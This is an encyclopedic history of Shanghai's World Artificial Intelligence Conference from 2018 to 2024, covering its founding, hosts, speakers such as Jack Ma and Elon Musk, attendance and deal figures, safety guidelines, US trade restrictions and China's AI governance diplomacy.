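# The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai: a history, 2018–2025

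## Why the conference was founded, and the first edition in 2018

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a yearly trade fair and forum on artificial intelligence (AI) in Shanghai. It began in September 2018 and held its eighth edition in July 2025. For about three days, companies show products in exhibition halls while scientists, executives and officials speak at nearby forums, which have numbered roughly a hundred a year recently. Start-ups and student teams enter competitions, and a jury gives the event's top honour, the SAIL award, to a handful of AI projects. Organisers also match buyers with sellers, and China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025) also describes a year-round support programme for start-ups.

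Chinese central government bodies and the city of Shanghai host the conference, so it interests people who study China's AI policy as well as robot vendors. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) gives the common account of its history, in which a forum for publicising domestic policy grew into a platform for China's global vision. The first edition fits that account slightly awkwardly, because much of the language of international cooperation was already present in 2018.

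### From a national plan to a city event

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, the country's first strategy devoted to AI. The plan called for AI to become a new source of economic growth by 2020. By 2025 Chinese researchers were to have made major breakthroughs and AI was to be integral to the economy, and by 2030 China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. Thome points out that the planners also thought a strong AI country needed standards and regulation.

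Plans like this leave much of the work to provinces and cities, which compete for the firms and the credit. Shanghai responded in October 2017 with its own policy document on "new-generation" AI, which aimed to use the city's position in finance, research and business to build a cluster of AI companies. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's five-year plan for the industry, *上海市人工智能产业发展“十四五”规划* (2021), dates the city's AI drive from that document and gives a total of 1,149 significant AI firms in Shanghai by the end of 2020.

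Thome calls WAIC a direct result of this national policy. The timing and purpose fit, although neither the 2017 plan nor the city's answer to it is known to have ordered a conference. In May 2018, the commission's *Division of Artificial Intelligence Development* (2018) listed coordinating WAIC among that office's duties. In its action plan for 2019–2021, the city used the language of industrial policy, describing WAIC as a "hub-type" platform for gathering innovation resources from around the world. In a local commentary at the time, *构筑上海高地 共同推动人工智能造福人类*, Wang (2018) gave similar reasons for choosing Shanghai, saying that the country's largest economic centre wanted technology firms and that a city of its size could use AI in public services and urban management.

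### The founding hosts

Deputy mayor Wu Qing presented the conference to the press on 4 July 2018. According to TechNode (2018), the State Council had approved it, and seven bodies would host it:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency, with a say in which industries and large projects get state backing.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) funds research programmes and had a leading part in carrying out the 2017 plan.
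- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes and regulates manufacturing, telecoms and software.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which English notices of the time call the National Internet Information Office, regulates online content and data.
- The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs a large network of research institutes.
- The Chinese Academy of Engineering advises the government on technology.
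- The Shanghai city government supplies the venue and most of the organising.

The foreign ministry was not among the hosts in 2018, but it was one of the ten that Huanqiu (2025) listed for 2025. If WAIC did become a diplomatic venue, this change is one of the firmer pieces of evidence, since a list of hosts is harder to exaggerate than a slogan.

The city's Commission of Economy and Informatization handles the daily work through its AI division and hires a contractor. An evaluation by the Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau puts the city's spending on the first four editions at 146.9 million yuan, roughly $22 million, but does not name the operating company. The evaluators gave the project 86.8 points, a "good" rating, but found that the contract was vague about what the operator had to deliver and how anyone would check it. They also found that the commission relied on an audit report and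 the operator's own summary, and did little to supervise how the operator spent the money. These findings bear on the attendance figures discussed later.

### Three days in September

The first edition ran from 17 to 19 September 2018 on the West Bund, a riverside district in Xuhui. Its theme was "A New Era Empowered by Artificial Intelligence". The exhibition had seven themed zones, or "planets", for finance, manufacturing, education, transport, health, retail and services. In *AI Algorithm Is High Point of Chinese AI Congress 2018*, Miao (2018) noted the driverless vehicles, drones and robots but was more impressed by the practical algorithms. One exhibitor was the company that runs Shanghai's metro, which carried more than 10 million passengers a day.

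President Xi Jinping sent a letter instead of attending. Li Qiang, then Shanghai's party secretary and later China's premier, read it aloud at the opening. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter to 2018 World Artificial Intelligence* (2018) summarises the letter. Xi wrote that AI was giving new energy to the economy and would improve public services and city management. He also wrote that it raised new problems in law, security, employment, ethics and government that countries would have to work on together. He added that China was willing to cooperate on technology, data sharing and markets.

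The letter mattered somewhat within China because it showed officials and company heads that the party leadership approved of the event. Within days, the founders of several AI firms were telling the newspaper *Wenhui Bao* that the letter had shown their industry the way. But Xi sent letters of this kind to rival events too. He had written to a technology expo in Chongqing less than four weeks earlier (Xinhua, *Xi sends congratulatory letter to Smart China Expo*, 2018), and he wrote to an AI congress in Tianjin the following spring (Xinhua, *Xi sends congratulatory letter to World Intelligence Congress*, 2019). The yearly internet conference in Wuzhen also received such letters. So the letter does not show that Xi ranked Shanghai's event above the others, and it committed the government to nothing specific.

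In Xinhua's summaries, the Chongqing letter is about the digital economy and the Tianjin letter is mostly about AI as a driver of growth. Only the Shanghai letter lists legal, security and ethical problems. The 2018 letter is the only one Xi is known to have sent to the Shanghai conference, and the only one Thome mentions in a history that runs up to 2026, when Xi first attended in person. He probably sent no others, though their absence from one history is weak evidence.

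Vice-Premier Liu He, China's chief negotiator in the trade talks with the United States, spoke next and made similar points. *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world* (He, 2018) reports that Liu promised support for basic research, private companies and intellectual property, and called for countries to tackle the ethical and legal questions jointly. Liu thought China had found its own path in AI, starting from market demand and working back towards theory.

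The heads of China's largest internet companies spoke next, and Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享* contains transcripts of several speeches. Jack Ma of the e-commerce group Alibaba preferred the term "machine intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", since a computer need not think like a brain, just as a car need not copy legs. He said governments should worry about whether driverless cars are safe and let the market decide whether taxi drivers keep their jobs. A presenter on the same stage said that government leads AI development and companies carry it out, which was somewhat at odds with Ma's view.

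Pony Ma, who runs the games and messaging company Tencent, spoke most directly about the United States. He saw American technology and Chinese uses for it as natural complements, and compared the rivalry to the Olympics. He also asked whether people can understand how an algorithm reaches its result, and whether they can keep AI from harming them, with a person answerable for its decisions. His other two questions were whether AI will reach everyone and whether it can repair its own flaws fast enough to be safe. Robin Li of the search company Baidu also discussed ethics, listing "safe and controllable" as the first of four principles, but he mainly argued that firms that fail to adopt AI will lose out to firms that do. He did not expect mass unemployment.

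American companies had a large presence at the conference. Xinhua's *International tech giants to establish AI centers in Shanghai* (2018) reports that Amazon's cloud division announced an AI research institute in Shanghai, its first in the Asia-Pacific region, to work on language processing focused on Mandarin. Microsoft announced a Shanghai branch of its Asian research laboratory, and an innovation centre with the local company INESA to turn research into applications. Alibaba and Baidu also promised centres. Google announced no laboratory at the event, but its AI tools, including a translation app and a drawing game, drew a capacity crowd.

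All this happened during a trade dispute, while Google's search engine was still blocked in China. According to *U.S. tech giants eye AI key to unlock China push* (Cadell, 2018), American firms wanted Chinese data and access to the market, while China wanted the research talent that mostly worked for American firms. Cadell saw little sign that an AI laboratory would help American firms enter other parts of the Chinese market. Amazon had already had to step back from its cloud business in China, and censorship and data rules had tightened over the previous two years. Tang Xiao'ou, head of the facial recognition company SenseTime, made light of the situation from the stage by inviting Google to "make humanity great again". He also launched an alliance of universities that included the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

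The United Nations' industrial development organisation, UNIDO, has been a partner since this first edition, but its role in 2018 was modest and focused on business promotion. UNIDO's *WAIC* mentions one industrial development official at the opening and a cooperation agreement that UNIDO's Shanghai office signed with YITU, a Chinese AI company.

### The safety initiative

On the second day, a forum on AI security issued the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development. *Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018) gives its main points. AI should respect privacy and treat people fairly. Laws and ethical norms should settle who is responsible for security in each kind of application. Developers and governments should try to prevent military abuse of AI from threatening world peace. Critical processes, such as machines improving or replicating themselves, should undergo risk assessment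 and security oversight.

That last clause is surprising to find at a trade fair in 2018, but the idea was not new. In January 2017, AI researchers meeting at Asilomar in California had agreed on a list of principles, including one that systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict safety measures. The Shanghai drafters may well have known about it.

He credits the text only to "industry experts and academicians". A report in *Wenhui Bao*, printed on the same page as Fan's *深度融合整体转型 主力军要上主战场* (2018), an unrelated piece on media reform, says only that people from the industry issued it. In July 2019 the city set up an expert committee on AI security under the computer scientist He Jifeng, and the committee at once published an initiative with almost the same title. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry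 Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019) lists eight aims, and at least five of them (a focus on the future, clear responsibilities, privacy, fair algorithms and peaceful use) match the 2018 text. The commission does not mention the earlier version. My best guess from the overlap is that the 2019 initiative was a reissue, perhaps by some of the same people, but the committee did not exist in September 2018 and the authorship of the 2018 text remains unknown.

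Neither newspaper reported any signatories to the initiative or any way of checking compliance. The *Wenhui Bao* reported that participants could see dangers in AI, but that what to do about them needed more thought. It also warned that any country choosing to slow its development of AI would take a serious risk in international competition. A day later, a seminar of about 250 lawyers, officials and business people issued a second Shanghai initiative, on AI and the rule of law.

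### Eight editions in numbers

The best source on exhibitors and floor space for 2018, 2019 and 2021 is the organisers' report, World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2021), which lists the three years side by side. The 2021 audience figure also comes from that report, and the 2018 attendance comes from China Daily. Xinmin Weekly (2020) counted the companies in the online-only exhibition of 2020, and Shine, a Shanghai news site, reported that year's views. The later rows come from CGTN's *World AI conference concludes in Shanghai with fruitful results* (2023), Shine's *Record 300,000 visitors attend World AI Conference* (2024) and Zhu's *WAIC closes with record attendance, major AI announcements* (2025). The 2023 attendance is inferred from Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *World AI conference in Shanghai breaks records* (2024), which says the 2024 crowd was nearly double the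 previous year's. A dash means there is no firm figure. English versions of the themes vary.

| Year | Dates | Theme | Exhibitors | Area (sq m) | On site | Online views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 17–19 Sept | A New Era Empowered by Artificial Intelligence | 142 | 5,000 | 72,000 | – |
| 2019 | 29–31 Aug | Intelligent World, Infinite Possibilities | 303 | 17,000 | – | – |
| 2020 | 9–11 July | Intelligent World, Shared Home | 150+ (virtual) | none | – | 250m |
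| 2021 | 8–10 July | Intelligent World, Intelligent City | 324 | 40,000 | 140,000 | 383m |
| 2022 | 1–3 Sept | Intelligent World, Boundless Metaverse | fewer than 2023 | less than 2023 | – | – |
| 2023 | 6–8 July | Intelligent World, Generated Future | 400+ | 50,000 | 150,000+ | – |
| 2024 | 4–6 July | Governing AI for Good and for All | 500+ | 52,000 | 300,000+ | 2bn |
| 2025 | 26–28 July | Global Solidarity in the AI Era | 800+ | 70,000+ | 350,000+ (estimate) | – |

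The exhibitor counts are the most reliable column, but even they conflict with other figures. The organisers later counted 142 exhibitors for 2018 and 303 for 2019. On the opening day in 2018, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization reported more than 200 AI companies, probably a higher figure because it included companies in the forums as well as the exhibition. Counts of 133 for 2018 and 400 for 2019 also circulate. The 400 may likewise include companies that only sent speakers.

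The attendance figures are less certain. The Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau gives a total of more than 500,000 on site for the first four editions. Subtracting 140,000 for 2021 and almost nobody for 2020 leaves some 360,000 for 2018 and 2019. If only 72,000 came in 2018, then 2019 drew nearly 290,000, which is hard to believe because that is about as many as in 2024, when the floor space was three times as large. The 72,000 probably counts people and the bureau's total counts visits, so that someone who came on three days is counted three times. For 2024, Shine does write "visits" where the city's commerce commission writes "visitors".

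One person can produce dozens of online views, and someone who watches for ten seconds may count as much as someone who stays all day. In 2021 the opening ceremony had 73 million views, and the next most popular session had 7.6 million. Around 130 million of that year's views came from a catch-all category for other online activity. In 2020, when the exhibition was entirely virtual, its halls had 2.36 million views by the last evening, under 1% of the total for the whole event.

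The reported totals are also inconsistent. The day after the 2021 edition closed, Ma and Ye (2021) reported 352 million views, which the organisers later raised to 383 million. UNIDO repeats the 352 million figure but describes it as "online and offline viewers". In 2025 Huanqiu put the online audience of all seven previous editions at 2.5 billion, although the claims for 2020, 2021 and 2024 alone add up to more than 2.6 billion.

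## 2019 to 2022: growth, American guests and the pandemic

American companies were prominent at the second edition, which ran from 29 to 31 August 2019. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division were among the main sponsors, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, spoke on the opening morning. The main venue moved to the Expo Center in Pudong, east of the river, but the West Bund kept some side events.

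### Musk and Ma on stage

Musk shared the stage with Jack Ma of Alibaba for 45 minutes. *AI face-off* (Dai, 2019) reports that they also had to answer prepared questions from Chinese internet users, which may be why the conversation jumped between AI, Mars, jobs and schools.

In the transcript that Boreham and Ding print in *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, Musk said that people underestimate AI because they imagine it as a clever human. He expected it to be so far ahead that people would understand it about as well as a chimpanzee understands people. He also argued that speech carries perhaps a few hundred bits of information per second while computers can exchange trillions, so a computer would find talking to a person like talking to a tree. He proposed a faster connection between brain and machine, which his company Neuralink was trying to build, and thought there was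 little time left to build it.

Ma did not really answer the point about speed. He distinguished cleverness, which comes from knowledge, from smartness, which comes from experience, and said computers may be cleverer than people. When he asked for an example of a man-made thing smarter than people, Musk named Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that play chess or Go. Ma replied that competing with a computer at chess was as silly as racing a car. In the Bloomberg exchanges that Caixin Global's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019) reprints, he went further and said that human beings can never create anything smarter than themselves. He also remarked that people cannot even make a mosquito, an argument that fits poorly with his point a year earlier that a car need not copy legs.

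Ma and Musk were closer in their views on work. Ma looked forward to a week of three four-hour days, with robots caring for the very old. Musk thought the last job would be writing AI software, until AI could do that too. CGTN (2019) noted that both men worried about a population collapse within about 20 years.

*Tesla's Musk, Alibaba's Ma talk aliens and AI, skip issues like trade* (2019), a Reuters report published in Dawn, lists three subjects that people had hoped to hear about but did not: the trade war, Ma's coming retirement and the factory Tesla was building in Shanghai. The report is right that neither man discussed the trade war, but it is wrong about the factory. In the transcript, Musk praises the factory warmly and says he is astounded by the pace of the work.

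Some of the audience were disappointed. One listener told Reuters that Musk and Ma "were each talking about their own separate topics", and another had heard Musk's views on AI many times before. A post by Sina Technology, a Chinese news site, called the opening a bit cold. The Next Web's *Elon Musk seemed unhinged ‘debating’ AI with Jack Ma* (2019) was harsher, describing awkward bickering. Clips of the debate still spread widely online. In Global Times' *China presents leading AI achievements at WAIC 2019* (2019), the industry analyst Xiang Ligang took Musk's visit as a sign that American companies and their government disagreed about China. That reading suited the hosts, but Musk also had business reasons to attend, since Tesla was finishing a factory and had a Model 3 on display in the hall.

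### Deals and pilot zones in 2019

Other exhibits were aimed less at consumers. IBM showed an AI assistant for astronauts, and Tencent showed a remote-controlled robot for inspecting chemical plants. The Shanghai company Westwell showed an electric lorry with no driver's cab, for which it had seven orders from an operator in Southeast Asia. TechNode (2019) photographed a robotaxi from the ride-hailing company Didi. Face recognition was common at the conference. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition giants unveil new technologies at World AI Conference* (2019) mentions payment terminals from Tencent and a system from OneConnect, an affiliate of the insurer Ping An, that was supposed to tell from loan applicants' faces whether they were lying.

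Companies and officials signed more than 70 deals over the three days, according to *Shanghai launches AI investment fund* (He, 2019). IBM promised an AI innovation centre, the German software company SAP a technical centre, and SenseTime a China headquarters. The city set up an investment fund with an initial 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) and offered to pay 30% of the cost of selected AI projects, up to 20 million yuan each. He (2019) also reports that the AI company Yitu joined banks in offering 50 billion yuan in credit. But according to the organisers' release, distributed by PR Newswire (2019), the banks would lend the money to five companies, so Yitu was more likely a borrower. The organisers also claimed more than 240,000 visitors, which is probably another count of visits rather than individual people.

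Many of the projects were for Pudong, where the city had started China's first AI "pilot zone" on 21 May 2019 with approval from the industry ministry (MIIT). The Pudong New Area government's *Shanghai building China's first pilot zone for AI application* (2019) lists three tasks for the zone, which are to gather core AI firms, get their products into use, and build services that support innovation. At the closing ceremony Pudong announced 50 projects, including a Huawei centre for 5G mobile technology and an operations centre for the face recognition company CloudWalk (the Pudong New Area government's *Pudong introduces 50 major AI projects* (2019)). Some of the 50 also appear in the conference's own list, so the two counts cannot be added together.

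A second pilot zone, for AI in health care, transport and residential communities, followed on 25 May. Xinhua's *Shanghai launches nation's 2nd pilot zone for AI* (2019) attributes it to the industry ministry (MIIT) and the city. But CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones*, a summary by an American research centre, attributes zones of this type to the science ministry (MOST), which created seven in 2019. Xinhua probably confused the two ministries, since the official it quotes came from the city's science commission.

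### The 2019 guidelines

On 30 August two of the conference's forums, one on AI security and one on law, issued the *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)*. The drafters planned to pick a few problems each year and chose five for 2019.

| Subject | Main risks | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Technical flaws, designers' biases, "black boxes" that developers cannot explain | Tests for key applications, explainable systems, supervision by government and industry |
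| Data | Leaks, theft, unauthorised transfers abroad, poor or contaminated data sets | Stricter data laws graded by type of use, shared databases, methods that need less data |
| Intellectual property | Patent and copyright rules that fit learned algorithms and machine-made works badly | Wider patent protection for algorithms, clear ownership of data, rights in AI works that count as original |
| Society and jobs | Unemployment, shortages of new skills, wealth gathering in a few firms | Supervision of industries that replace workers, retraining, redistribution of income |
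| Legal liability | Many possible culprits, from designer to user to hacker | Liability in proportion to fault, insurance for harm that nobody could have foreseen |

The drafters held that a "weak" AI product, meaning one without general intelligence, is a tool and cannot be a legal person. Its designer, producer, operator or user is liable for what it does, and a hacker is liable for harm caused by a break-in. The drafters also mentioned future systems with "self-awareness" as a possible source of wrongdoing, but they proposed no liability rule for them.

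This document is more legalistic than the 2018 safety initiative. It has no clause on military use or on machines that copy or improve themselves, though it mentions loss of control as a danger of opaque algorithms. It is far more specific about employment, and its drafters wanted the state to slow or steer the replacement of workers.

The guidelines had no legal force. No ministry signed them, and the drafters are anonymous. The Chinese text appeared as an image in an article on Guangming Wang, a website tied to a Communist Party newspaper, and there appears to be no English version. The guidelines show what Chinese lawyers and officials were discussing in 2019, but are poor evidence of what the government had decided.

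### The American trade blacklist

Less than six weeks after the closing ceremony, the US government added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which bars them from receiving American goods, software or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) took effect on 9 October and covers twenty police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies: Dahua, Hikvision, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, Xiamen Meiya Pico, Yitu and Yixin. The bureau linked all of them to repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It would review licence applications for a few categories of goods case by case and presume refusal for everything else.

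At least three of the eight companies had been prominent in Shanghai that August. *Curtain Rises on World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai* (Liao, 2019) reports that SenseTime had announced its headquarters, Yitu had the credit deal, and iFlytek had won one of the conference's awards. Huawei, which also won an award, had been on the list since May 2019 (Fortune, 2019). The United States added CloudWalk in May 2020. It is less clear whether the other five companies had stands in 2019.

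The listing did not drive these companies out of later editions, because it restricts only what American firms may supply to them. SenseTime hosted a forum at the next conference, in 2020. Its chief executive spoke in 2021, and the company exhibited again in 2022. By then Washington had also restricted American investment in SenseTime, which led the company to postpone its share sale in December 2021. Hawkins (2020) writes in *Banned, But Not Broken* that the first listing had hurt the company less than one might think. The effect on American participation is harder to judge.

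### 2020: holograms and a forecast

The third edition, from 9 to 11 July 2020, took place in the first year of the covid-19 pandemic, when few foreigners could enter China. The organisers moved the exhibition online and held a ceremony in Shanghai with a local audience. *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020 opened* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2020) describes a mixture of live speeches, holograms, video and audio. Li Qiang, the city's party secretary, spoke in person. Jack Ma appeared as a hologram. According to Yicai Global (2020), Pony Ma of Tencent took part by voice call.

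The heads of two United Nations agencies sent video speeches: Li Yong of UNIDO, and Zhao Houlin of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for telecoms. They outranked the single UNIDO official of 2018. But both men were Chinese nationals, and a recorded speech takes little effort, so the change probably means less than it appears to. The industry minister, Miao Wei, mentioned international governance in a speech mostly about industry.

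Much of the programme was about the pandemic. Ma said that AI had cut the time needed to read a lung scan from 10 or 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, talked about early-warning systems that could slow the spread of disease (He, 2020, *AI to unleash growth, experts say*). Another Turing winner, John Hopcroft, was more worried about security. He expected hackers rather than tanks to fight future wars and wanted AI systems that could withstand attack (Chen, 2020, *如何给AI安一颗“良芯”？*).

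In his video appearance, Musk said he was "extremely confident" of level five autonomy and thought it would happen "very quickly", according to China Daily's *Quotable quotes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2020). At level five, the highest on the industry's scale, a car drives itself anywhere a person could, and nobody has to be ready to take over. Musk reportedly thought Tesla could reach it that same year.

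Tesla did not reach level five autonomy in 2020, and its customers still had to watch the road for years afterwards. In June 2025 the company opened a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, but the cars drove only in part of the city and carried a Tesla employee, which is well short of level five. No carmaker is known to have reached it since.

On the last day of the 2020 conference, the acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. At the same ceremony, companies including Baidu and Huawei signed deals for more than 30 billion yuan (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). The laboratory released an open-source platform, OpenXLab, at the 2021 conference. Jin (2021), in *Shanghai AI Lab Releases OpenXLab*, says the platform was meant to spare other researchers from repeating costly development work.

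### 2021: a full hall and Henry Kissinger

Visitors returned to the Expo halls from 8 to 10 July 2021, but most guests from abroad still appeared by video. Li Qiang opened the event with a speech about digitising the city. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's *2021 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Held in Shanghai* (2021) lists the other speakers, including Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's leader, a UNIDO director, the heads of Baidu and Tencent, and the Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis. Roland Busch, chief executive of the German engineering company Siemens, also gave a keynote.

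The academy's list omits the most surprising guest, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state who had arranged the American opening to China in 1971. Kissinger, then 98, told the conference that neither country should seek a monopoly in AI and that the two governments had to keep talking. *China, U.S. Should Avoid Trying to Monopolize Tech, Kissinger Says* (Walsh, 2021) quotes him as saying that safe development is possible only "if both sides agree on some limitations". This was a direct appeal for arms-control thinking, made while the two governments were quarrelling about human rights, trade and the pandemic. But Kissinger had been out of office since 1977 and could not speak for anyone in Washington, so his address is weak evidence that WAIC had become a diplomatic venue.

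Shine's *New AI chip, robot make debut at exhibition* highlights a chip from Canaan, the Walker X humanoid robot from Ubtech and a driverless minibus from SenseTime. Robin Li of Baidu told the audience that robotaxis would be cheaper than ordinary ride-hailing and would reach 30 Chinese cities in two or three years (Shi, 2021, in *Quotable quotes from WAIC 2021*). At the next conference he reported a million orders and service in more than ten cities. State Council of China (2021) lists 26 projects at the 2021 closing, together worth over 10 billion yuan, a third of the previous year's total.

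### 2022: after the lockdown

From late March to the end of May 2022, Shanghai confined most of its 25 million people to their homes to stop the spread of covid-19. The fifth WAIC took place from 1 to 3 September, two months later in the year than the previous two conferences, probably because of the lockdown. *Shanghai to host WAIC 2022 next month* (Fang, 2022) calls it the first national-level event in the city since the lockdown, and Gulf News (2022) reports strict controls. The exhibition was smaller than in 2021, when more than 300 exhibitors filled 40,000 square metres. *The 5th World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Wang, 2022) reports more than 200 exhibitors on 15,000 square metres.

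Most sessions were online, which suited that year's subject, the metaverse, meaning shared virtual worlds that people enter as animated figures. In July the city had published a plan for a metaverse economy of 350 billion yuan within three years. Unity, an American maker of game software, supplied the technology for a virtual conference hall. The hall had 370,000 visits (Zhu, 2022, *Success as WAIC attracts 638m online views*), but only about 10,000 people used it for the opening session (Shine, *AI ready to reshape all industries as WAIC speakers share visions*). Less than three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the metaverse was no longer the industry's main focus.

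Companies signed 25 projects at the closing, worth nearly 15 billion yuan. Officials also gave running totals, which are hard to reconcile. Wang, citing the organisers, reports 155 projects worth 110.7 billion yuan for the first four editions, but a China Daily page gives the same figures for 2020 and 2021 alone. *2022 WAIC Deals Bring Two-Year Total to USD13.1 Billion, Official Says* (Jin, 2022) reports 195 projects worth 90.5 billion yuan over two years, including 2022, although the closing ceremonies of 2021 and 2022 account for only 51 projects and about 25 billion yuan. Officials may have included side events, such as the signing of 22 Pudong projects that Yicai Global (2022) values at over 5 billion yuan, but that would not close the gap. All these sums are pledges and don't show what companies later spent.

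Foreign companies still took part in 2022. Meta's head for China spoke at the opening, Amazon entered the awards, and the organisers arranged parallel sessions in North America, Europe, Singapore and South Korea. By 2023, however, American firms were no longer in the top tier of sponsors. Silicon UK's *US Firms Keep Low Profile At Shanghai AI Conference* reports that three American companies were "strategic partners" in 2019, while the only American sponsor in 2023 was the chipmaker Qualcomm, one tier lower. Huawei and SenseTime, both on the Entity List, were by then among the main sponsors. Qu's *China’s biggest AI conference kicks off this week* also reports fewer American sponsors than in 2019. Neither article lists the sponsors for the years in between, so the drop could date from the blacklist, the closed border or the American chip controls of October 2022.

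## 2023 and 2024: generative AI and a diplomatic meeting added to the fair

The sixth edition, from 6 to 8 July 2023, was the first since the release of ChatGPT. Exhibitors brought more than 30 large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from huge quantities of text to answer questions and write. *Over 30 LLMs Go on Show at WAIC 2023* (Liu, 2023) reports that the main developers had their own area in the hall.

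### Chatbots and robots in 2023

The newspaper Wenhui Bao (Wenhui Daily, 2023) named the best-known Chinese models on the programme: Baidu's Ernie, Alibaba's Tongyi, Huawei's Pangu, iFlytek's Spark, SenseTime's SenseNova and Fudan University's MOSS. It also reported that a team from OpenAI was expected, though it is unclear whether one came. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, then three years old, launched its own family of models at the opening ceremony. Shanghai Daily's *New and advanced AI tech debuted at WAIC, with diverse applications* (2023) describes one of the products closer to ordinary office work, an assistant from the software company Kingsoft that made a slide presentation with one click.

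More than 20 robots were on show. Tesla brought its humanoid Optimus, and the Shanghai company Fourier Intelligence launched the GR-1, which is 1.65 metres tall. According to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023), the robot could walk at 5 kilometres an hour and carry 50 kilograms.

In an eight-minute video, Elon Musk praised China's abilities in AI and said robots might one day outnumber people, a change he thought people should handle carefully. Qu and Cao (2023) note in *Elon Musk says he has faith in China’s ability to develop AI* that he did not mention the American export controls on chips, then the Chinese industry's biggest problem. TechNode's *Elon Musk praises China's AI prowess* (2023) reports that he also expected Tesla to reach "level four or five" self-driving by the end of the year, though he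 called this speculation. He had made much the same forecast at the 2020 conference, and neither forecast came true.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, argued that open source is the only way to make AI platforms safe, beneficial and useful. LeCun was not neutral, since Meta was releasing models for others to build on. His argument also suited an audience of Chinese developers who could use those models. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner based in China, thought the next goal was robots that see, hear and learn new skills in any surroundings. Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023) reports both talks and lists the winners of the SAIL award, including Huawei's cloud business and Qualcomm.

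The most diplomatic event of 2023 was probably the launch of UNIDO's Global Alliance on AI for Industry and Manufacturing, or AIM-Global. UNIDO wanted the alliance to support research, write ethical guidelines and advise governments, with AI centres in several regions. A deputy mayor of Shanghai and UNIDO's deputy head launched it with people from Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, China Telecom, a Shanghai university and a German innovation centre. The only foreign government representative UNIDO listed was a vice-minister from Venezuela.

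### The groundwork in Beijing and New York

Chinese diplomacy outside Shanghai in late 2023 prepared the way for the 2024 conference. On 18 October 2023, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's UN ambassador forwarded the text to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). At the start of November, China attended the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

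The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has eleven proposals. Many governments could have written several of them: keep AI under human control, protect privacy, avoid discrimination, test systems according to risk, and be prudent with military uses. Others are more recognisably Chinese: every country, whatever its size or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. China also opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries or disrupt the supply chain. The text did not name the United States, but Washington had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China for a year. The last proposal supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

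The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 1 July 2024, three days before the conference opened. China proposed it and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). It is about "capacity-building", which means helping poorer countries get the networks, skills and trained people they need to build or use AI.

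The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution sponsored by China, encourages richer members to share knowledge, train staff and set up joint laboratories. It also encourages them to transfer technology, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner can still refuse. Its call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" resembles China's complaint about export controls, but is mild enough that the United States let it through. The resolution excludes military AI and provides no money, though it requires the Secretary-General to report back on the problems developing countries face. The American Society of International Law points out that it followed a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the Assembly had adopted in March. The two resolutions came within four months of each other, and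 neither was binding.

### 2024: a new title, new hosts and the premier

In 2024 the organisers renamed the event the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Its forums ran from 4 to 6 July, and the exhibition stayed open for one more day. On 2 July a foreign ministry spokesperson announced that Premier Li Qiang would speak at the opening. She said the aims were to build platforms for international cooperation and to develop an "open, fair and effective governance mechanism" (China's State Council, 2024).

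The foreign and education ministries also joined the hosts that year. The previous edition had eight hosts: the seven founding hosts and the China Association for Science and Technology, an umbrella body for scientific societies that had joined by 2021 (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2023). Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024) and UNIDO (2024) list the same nine for 2024. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, one of the founding hosts, is missing from both lists for no stated reason.

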